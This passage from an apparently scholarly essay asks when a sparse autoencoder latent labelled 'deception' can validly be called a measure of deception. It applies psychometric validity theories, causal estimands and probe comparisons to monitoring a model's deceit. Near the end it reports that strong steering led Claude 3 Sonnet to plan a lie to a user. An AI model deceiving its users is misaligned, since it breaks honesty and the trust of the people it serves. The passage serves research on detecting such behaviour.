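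The study also fills the reliability cells. A counterpart of the bright-clean latent passed the validation tests in three of the four SAEs, while the latent for noisy events passed every available check in only one. The intervention evidence is narrower. Neither output measures several concepts, so the study could not test whether removing a latent changed a rival concept.

Matching would also be harder for language. A researcher testing a deception latent can match passages on length, genre and sentiment, but she can match on a confound such as whispering only if she thinks of it first.

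### Latents and people

In most of this literature, people judge latents one at a time. In *SAEExplainer*, three annotators each read descriptions of 50 latents. For each latent, they saw two texts with similar meanings and chose the one they thought activated it. On average, they were right 43.67 times with the paper's descriptions and 31.67 times with a rival method's, compared with 25 expected from guessing. Because the texts are similar, this is a discriminant test of the descriptions. But the annotators did not rate the texts for several concepts, so their answers cannot show whether a "deception" latent follows ratings of secrecy more closely than ratings of deception.

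*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) comes closer to a crossed design. It assesses summaries on four quality criteria using probes, SAE latents and the scores of language model judges. Of the 140 latents that distinguished high-scoring from low-scoring summaries, 113 had automatic descriptions. Of these descriptions, 36 concerned numbers or quantities, 21 code or markup, and 50 topics with no evident relation to evaluating text. The latents may be tracking something incidental to quality, or the descriptions, which a small language model wrote from top-activating examples, may miss what the latents respond to in summaries. Human ratings of the same summaries, both for quality and for the properties the descriptions name, could help distinguish between these explanations.

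Interpretability scores may not converge either. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared established metrics for SAEs on vision models and found that the metrics did not correlate with one another or with a further score that the researchers had adapted. If a researcher replaced the human raters with one of these metrics, the result would therefore depend on which metric they chose.

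### Checking the "not tested" verdicts

The Mechanistic Validity project, which published *Case Study*, rates SAE features as a class on 27 criteria from five fields. They pass only one, which asks whether the claim states its level of explanation. Six criteria have the verdict "not tested", and other studies bear on most of them:

| Criterion | Evidence from other studies |
|---|---|
| The latent responds to its concept and not to related ones | Tested for reasoning by Ma and colleagues, with poor results, and for event quality in the neutrino model, with a few successes |
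| Ablation impairs only the labelled behaviour | Partly tested, by the matched controls in the neutrino model |
| Steering leaves other behaviour alone | Tested by Mueller and colleagues for four concepts, with mostly poor results |
| Different kinds of intervention agree | Partly tested in the neutrino model, by removing, replacing and rescaling activations |
| The feature survives a change of training data or layer | Partly tested. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, and the neutrino model had a latent for detector depth in layer 2 but none in the last layer |
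| The same feature exists in other models | Not tested for SAE latents in these studies |

Scherbakov and colleagues come closest to testing the last criterion. The pattern of similarities among their 1,036 vectors was nearly the same in three models, with a median rank correlation of 0.99 per concept, but the vectors did not come from SAEs.

*Case Study* describes the typical latent accurately, since tests have covered only a few dozen concepts and nobody has tested most latents in this way. But "not tested" is too strong for the field as a whole, and for steering it also makes the evidence look better than it is. The page is also wrong that no comparisons between methods exist. Mueller and colleagues scored latents and probes against the same labels, as Chanin and colleagues had done for the first letters of words.

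### The missing comparison

The filled cells suggest that some SAE latents can detect simple, clearly different concepts, though usually less well than a probe, and that a latent that detects a concept well may not control it selectively. They provide very little evidence about neighbouring concepts, which matter most for a label such as "deception". The best evidence on neighbouring concepts comes from vectors that are not SAE latents, and for those vectors, changing the writer can have a larger effect than changing the concept.

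The missing comparison is a full matrix for several neighbouring concepts, with human ratings as one of the methods, and a steering table for the same latents. Much of the material already exists. Scherbakov and colleagues have released their stories, and one of the models they studied, Gemma-2-9B, has public SAEs. The set would also need stories in which one concept is present without its neighbour, such as a warm host who fails to notice that a guest is grieving, or a cold doctor who understands exactly what a patient feels.

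## What licenses calling a feature a concept

Suppose someone fills in the missing matrix and finds that the scores of the latent labelled "deception" agree with human ratings and distinguish deception from secrecy, fiction and whispering. Whether this justifies saying that the latent measures deception, or that it is the model's concept of deception, depends on what validity is. Psychologists have three main accounts of validity, which can lead to different conclusions about the same latent.

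### A place in a network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl hold that saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the interlocking set of laws a nomological network. Its laws connect constructs with observable quantities, constructs with one another, or observables with one another. A construct is admissible only if at least some of the laws in its network involve observables.

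A small network for deception might contain these laws:

- A passage in which somebody forges a document, or makes a promise they intend to break, contains deception.
- Every forgery is a deception, but many secrets are not.
- Deception is more common in thrillers than in technical manuals.
- A model that is deceiving its user gives false answers to questions that it answers correctly in other circumstances.

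If the latent's activations fit these laws, the researcher may adopt the label, though on this account she never proves it correct. Varied predictions support the label more than similar ones. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a scale derived from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone and among professional actors. Clinicians familiar with the scale would have predicted both results, though it is hard to think of a plain description that covers both groups. Similarly, a latent that fires on forged invoices, polite lies and feints in chess has more support than one that fires on 300 forged invoices, provided that somebody predicted the feints.

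People who use a label also have to accept the same network for it. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can support the label for one and refute it for the other. "Deception" has the same problem, since some people count a true statement chosen to mislead and others count only falsehoods.

A failed prediction does not show what went wrong. If a latent labeled "deception" does not activate on white lies, the label may be wrong, the law that white lies are deceptions may be wrong, or the test passages may have been too short to make the lie clear. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise the nomological network, but they regard this as redefining the construct and require new data for the new definition.

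### A separate argument for each use

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of scores and the actions based on them. Messick's definition of a score covers any summary of consistent behaviour, including that of objects, so it can include a latent's activation. Michael Kane later refined this approach, which Freiesleben calls the inferential account. Under this account, evidence and assumptions must justify each step from a measurement to its interpretation and use.

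A developer who wants to stop a model's deceptive answers might infer from an active latent that the answer resembles deceptive text, then that the model is deceiving the user, and finally that the system should withhold the answer. A held-out test on stories supports only the first inference. That inference is enough for a researcher who uses the same latent to collect examples of lying from a large corpus. With a hypothetical precision of 0.95 and sensitivity of 0.19, the latent would be good for collecting examples but useless as an alarm, because it would miss 81% of deceptive cases.

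Messick describes two threats to validity, and both can affect the same latent. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure is too narrow, like a deception latent that fires only on forged documents. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. For example, whispering might affect a deception latent's activation. Whether this variance does any harm depends on the measure's purpose. In Messick's example, a test of subject knowledge also requires a lot of reading. The reading is a fault if the score is meant to represent knowledge, but not if it is meant to predict success in a job that requires both. Similarly, a latent that responds to whispering could legitimately predict which film scenes contain lies without measuring lying.

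Messick counts the social consequences of using a test as evidence for its validity. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" then covers two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and for how people use it. It is better to keep these separate for latents, because the harm an alarm based on a latent does by wrongly blocking honest answers is a good reason not to install the alarm, but not evidence of what the latent measures.

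### An attribute that causes the score

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Their *Validity and Truth* defines validity as the truth of the proposition that the scores measure the attribute. On this account, a latent could be a valid measure of deception before anyone had tested it. It would be invalid if the attribute did not exist, however much evidence supported it.

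Deceit does exist in texts, so what remains is to vary it and measure the latent's activation. Suppose a seller in a story says that a car has never been in a crash. One version of the story includes the earlier sentence "She crashed the car in March", and the other has "She cleaned the car in March" instead. The seller's statement is the same in both versions but is a lie only in the first, so a latent that responds to deceit should be more active on it there. Testing many such pairs with different lies would rule out the possibility that the difference is due to the word "crashed".

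Steering tests the effects of changing a latent's score, so it does not test whether the concept causes the score. Pushing up the mercury in a thermometer does not warm the room, yet the thermometer measures temperature. A latent that fails every steering test can therefore still be a valid measure of deceit in text.

The definition has a weakness, however, because it seems to count a latent that fires on whispering as a measure of deceit. In film dialogue, characters whisper because they are lying, so variation in deceit causes variation in the latent's activation. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, defend a causal account that requires the relation to be sufficiently strong. This requirement excludes the whispering latent if people in the texts often whisper for other reasons, but not if they whisper only when they lie. Researchers who accept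 the causal account therefore still need discriminant evidence.

Higgins and colleagues also distinguish the validity potential of a procedure from the realised validity of particular scores. This distinction is useful for SAEs because a latent's encoder may respond to deceit very well in general, yet TopK may set the latent's activation to zero on one deceptive passage because other latents had larger activations. The procedure then has high validity potential, but its score for that passage is wrong.

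### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben argues that the nomological account is the best for research on the capabilities of language models. He objects to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality, rather than just behave as if it did. He considers the reply that interpretability researchers could find these attributes inside the model, but thinks the evidence so far is fragmentary and mainly concerns narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He objects to the inferential account because it offers little help in deciding what a test measures. Kane himself accepts that theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

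Freiesleben's argument concerns benchmark scores and applies only partly to latents. Under the causal account, a researcher who claims only that a latent detects deceit in text makes no controversial commitment, since nobody doubts that texts contain lies. But claiming that the model represents its own answer as false commits the researcher to the existence of that representation in the model, and the only way to avoid this commitment is to withdraw the claim.

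Correlations may also fail to determine which latent measures which construct. Suppose a nomological network predicts a correlation of 0.5 between deception and secrecy, and of 0.4 between each of them and fiction. Exchanging the names "deception" and "secrecy" leaves every prediction the same, so two latents would fit the network equally well with their labels reversed. Adding a prediction about sealed ballots, which are secret but deceive nobody, would distinguish the two constructs. Borsboom and colleagues doubt that psychologists can fix the meaning of many of their terms this way. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks have been too simple, because testing the same people on many constructs is difficult, whereas running one model on more tasks is easy.

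Psychology's record gives some reason for caution. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Scoring a million texts with a latent is easy, but someone still has to work out how strongly deception should correlate with secrecy and find people to rate both. For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported hierarchy of human cognitive abilities, though he accepts that models may need a different one.

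He answers the complaint that correlations are not enough by saying that a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. This is usually true, but causes can cancel each other out. Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights that oppose part of the main signal. If a counterweight were exactly as strong as the signal, the cause would have no visible correlation with the output.

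The network is therefore the right tool for defining "deception" and testing whether a latent detects it. Claims about what the model represents or uses also need the causal account. Freiesleben mentions a proposal to combine the accounts in roughly this way, using causal interpretations where possible. Such interpretations are possible much more often for latents than for benchmark scores, because researchers can change a model's activations directly.

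### Stating the causal quantity

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to make the causal part of a claim explicit. They ask for the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions that would reveal it, and the equivalence class (all the hypotheses that researchers cannot distinguish with the available evidence).

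For the claim that a model uses the deception latent when it gives false answers, the estimand could be

effect = P(false answer | do(z = 0)) − P(false answer)

where the probabilities are averages over questions that the model is able to answer correctly. The expression do(z = 0) means that the researcher sets the latent's activation to zero, instead of selecting cases where it happened to be zero. The intervention class might be ablation on every token of the prompt and the answer, with the SAE's error term restored. A clearly negative effect would support the claim that the model uses something the latent contributes. But the equivalence class would still include the hypothesis that the latent makes the model secretive and that secretive answers tend to be false. To exclude it, the researcher would need a second outcome, such as how often the model withholds true information.

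Joshi and colleagues illustrate equivalence with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look the same and weigh the same, but a magnet can distinguish them. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover them separately from that data, however well it fits.

They sort claims by the rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. An SAE's reconstruction and an automatic label's accuracy on held-out text are both on the lowest rung. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The researchers assigned common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs, so the figure partly reflects their reading of those verbs.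 They stress that it does not show the findings are unreliable.

They also hold that descriptions and interventions cannot fix a feature's meaning precisely, and that doing so takes counterfactual evidence. But an intervention can supply some of that evidence. Unlike a doctor, who cannot both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with z at its usual value and once with z at zero. If she also fixes the random choices in sampling, she directly observes whether that answer would have changed. She cannot observe the answer the model would have given if it had not been deceiving her unless she first knows which internal change amounts to not deceiving her. The difficulty is in connecting the concept to the activations, which requires a discriminant test as well as a causal one.

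### Usefulness on real tasks

Other researchers prefer to judge interpretability by its results. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team at Google DeepMind now chooses proxy tasks, testable problems on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being evaluated was one influence on him. On this view, researchers should trust a method if it beats simpler methods on proxy tasks, whatever its scores for reconstruction or interpretability.

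*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues including Nanda, compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. Most of the experiments were on Gemma-2-9B. The ordinary probes used the model's activations on the last token and were of five kinds, from logistic regression to a small neural network. The SAE probes were sparse probes on 16 or 128 latents.

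Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner choosing among probing methods, with and without SAE probes as options. For each task, the practitioner tried every method and kept the one with the best validation score, because choosing by test score would favour the larger set of options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

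They had expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, because a dictionary of meaningful latents should make it easier to find the right pattern in poor data. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half the labels. On average, SAE probes did not improve performance in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, such as by being in another language, they often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

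One shifted task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Of the eight latents chosen for it, one was described as "mentions of living rooms" and another as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Using only the living-room latent raised the AUROC on the shifted texts by 0.024. Pruning also helped on a second task, but a third, recognising politicians among historical figures, seemed to need all eight latents. So a description can sometimes help remove a latent that was predictive by accident, although pruning did not make SAE probes better than ordinary ones overall.

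Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. It trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and probes on SAE latents generalised worse to new kinds of request than ordinary linear probes did. The team then deprioritised fundamental SAE research. In later work on steering, however, better choices of latents and labels brought SAEs close to the performance of light fine-tuning in some tests, though still below that of prompting.

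Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if whatever produced it carries over to the real goal. They cite the failure of SAE probes on shifted texts as an example. Their objection is sound, but it applies to any method, and a pragmatist can partly answer it by testing on more varied tasks.

### Losing to a probe

A latent that classifies passages less accurately than a probe may still be a valid measure of a concept, because the probe can use cues other than the concept. In a hypothetical test of 500 deceptive and 500 honest passages, film scripts supply 450 of the deceptive ones and news reports supply 450 of the honest ones. A probe that recognises only film scripts classifies 900 of the 1,000 passages correctly. A latent that fires on 300 of the deceptive passages and none of the honest ones classifies 800 correctly.

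| | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy with film and news equally common in both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that recognises film scripts | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Latent that fires on 60% of deceptions | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The second column assumes that the latent works equally well on films and news. The probe does better in the original comparison even though it does not measure deception.

This example gives SAEs only limited support. If latents usually worked this way, SAE probes should have improved relative to other probes when Kantamneni and colleagues changed the kind of text, but they did not. The example shows only that losing to a probe does not prove a latent invalid. Beating a probe does not prove it valid either, since a latent for whispering could beat every probe on film dialogue.

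Probes and latents also have different uses. A probe requires labelled examples, so a developer must suspect a concept before she can look for it. An SAE may produce a latent for something she had not thought of, which would be valuable even if a probe trained afterwards detected it better. If a probe does perform better, that is a good reason to use it as the detector. The latent's weaker performance counts against its label only if the latent also fails on texts where the rival explanations do not apply.

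### An instrument that builds its object

An SAE has no latents until somebody trains it, and the researcher chooses how many it will have and roughly how many can be active together, so a critic can fairly say that the SAE creates the features it is supposed to discover.

Cronbach and Meehl use the history of the thermometer, which is also a constructed instrument, to show how evidence can justify the interpretation of a scale. The notion of temperature began with the feeling that some objects are hotter than others. The height of a mercury column agreed with that feeling, different observers agreed on the height, and the melting point of a substance turned out to be nearly constant on the new scale. Kinetic theory later explained why mercury expands. Nobody had designed the column to make melting points constant, so that regularity was evidence that its height measured temperature.

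Evidence that a latent measures a concept has to come from results that training does not itself produce. Sparse codes and close reconstruction do not show this, because training optimizes for both. But training does not require a latent labelled "deception" to fire on lies the labeller never saw, to stay inactive on text about sealed ballots, which are secret but not deceptive, or to have a selective effect when ablated. Passing these tests is therefore evidence for the label, even though the latent is artificial.

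This reply supports treating latents as measures, but not as the units of the model, because dictionaries of different widths can divide the same concepts differently and all be accurate.

### Concepts without a human word

A model may sort the world in ways that people do not. Joshi and colleagues compare interpreting such a model to meeting an unknown civilisation, where a word used on cold days might refer to temperature, discomfort or a metaphor. They suggest that some structures will need new words, and warn that interpreters who look only for familiar concepts could miss the ones that matter.

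The nomological account allows new words, because a construct gets its meaning from its laws rather than from a dictionary. A researcher could call a latent's concept "K", give raters a set of examples, and ask them to sort new texts. If the raters agree with one another and the latent's activations match their sorting, "K" has some empirical content. In time, the latent might become a better measure of K than the raters' judgments. Psychologists first accepted the Binet intelligence scale because its scores matched teachers' judgments. Cronbach and Meehl observe that if three teachers later called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would not conclude that the test had failed.

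A new word for K is less help to the developer who wanted to detect deception. If K overlaps with deception in 80% of cases, the label "deception" is wrong in the other 20%, and saying that the model has its own concept of deception doesn't fix that. She has to find out what happens in those cases.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching internal features to everyday categories such as belief and intention is too fragile to show what states a model has, and that researchers should combine it with severe tests of behaviour in realistic settings. They are right in the case of a model's own deceit. To call an answer deceptive, a researcher needs to know that the model can give the true answer and that it departs from it in some systematic way, and an activation alone shows neither. Behaviour alone is not enough either,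 because an honest mistake and a lie can have the same wording.

### Concepts without a single direction

An SAE gives each latent one decoder direction, but a concept may occupy a plane or a larger subspace. Probes that find different directions for "deception" could then all be valid but incomplete views of one representation, as Joshi and colleagues describe them.

Two datasets can give very different directions for deception. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, where u represents outright lies and v represents lies of omission. Suppose deceptive and honest texts differ by 0.9u + 0.1v in a dataset of mostly outright lies, and by 0.1u + 0.9v in a dataset of mostly omissions. The cosine between these differences is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. A researcher who compared only the directions would probably conclude that at least one of them does not represent deception, although both are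 in the plane spanned by u and v.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification needs only a representation that keeps the classes linearly separable, that steering needs the right subspace, and that editing individual facts needs the individual elements. A latent for outright lies could therefore be a valid detector of them even if the model's wider concept of deception is two-dimensional. Calling it "the deception feature" would be a mistake, because that name also covers omissions and implies that there is only one such direction.

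### Interpretations and features

Whether a feature can itself be valid depends on the account of validity. Cronbach and Meehl write that one validates only "a principle for making inferences", and Messick likewise assigns validity to the meaning of scores, so on their accounts the question may seem confused. Borsboom and colleagues disagree and treat validity as a fact about the test, namely whether its scores measure an attribute.

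For latents, the dispute makes less practical difference than it appears to. The claim "This latent's activation measures deceit in film dialogue" is both an interpretation and a proposition that is true or false of the latent, so both sides can test it with the same experiments. They would disagree about an untested latent. Borsboom and colleagues could already call it valid, whereas Messick would say nobody yet has grounds for interpreting it.

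Both sides also have reason to reject calling a feature "validated" without further detail. A latent may measure deceit well in film dialogue but poorly in a model's answers. Readers can check the description only if it specifies the concept, the kind of text and the claim being made.

### Evidence for each claim

The accounts together suggest what each reading of the label "deception" requires. The entries apply to a single latent or to a group of latents the researcher chose in advance.

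| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that does not count | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It detects deceit in text | High precision and sensitivity on new texts from several sources, where secrecy and fiction vary independently of deceit | Top-activating passages, reconstruction scores, the dictionary's benchmark rank, steering | It fires as readily on honest secrets as on lies |
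| The model represents its own deceit with it | It is active when the model knows its answer is false, and silent when the model gives the same false answer by mistake. A counterpart returns under new seeds | Success on stories about liars, a probe's accuracy, agreement between seeds by itself | It is equally active on lies and on honest mistakes with the same wording |
| The model uses it to deceive | Ablation at natural strength reduces false answers more than matched controls do, and leaves secrecy and fluency mostly unchanged | A correlation with false answers, strong activation, steering far beyond the natural range | Ablating it together with related latents leaves the rate of false answers unchanged, with compensation ruled out |

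The bright-clean latent in the neutrino model is one of the best-supported SAE features, and the same questions apply to it, with brightness and low noise in place of deceit. It passed detection tests on new and matched events, it had validated counterparts under other seeds, and its response to artificial noise is the kind of evidence the causal account requires. Ablations with matched controls support the claim that the network uses the latent, and therefore that the latent is a representation. But they support this use only in predicting the network's own error, not in estimating direction, and no experiment tested whether removing the latent would disturb the processing of a rival property.

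The evidence for relabelling the secrecy latent in Claude 3 Sonnet as "deception" would be weak. Its top passages do not count as evidence for detection, and there is no evidence for representation because Templeton and colleagues did not compare Claude's lies with its honest mistakes. The evidence for use would be the lie that Claude planned under strong steering. That result justifies saying that the direction can push Claude towards deceiving a user, but it does not justify an alarm that treats the latent's ordinary activation as a sign of lying.
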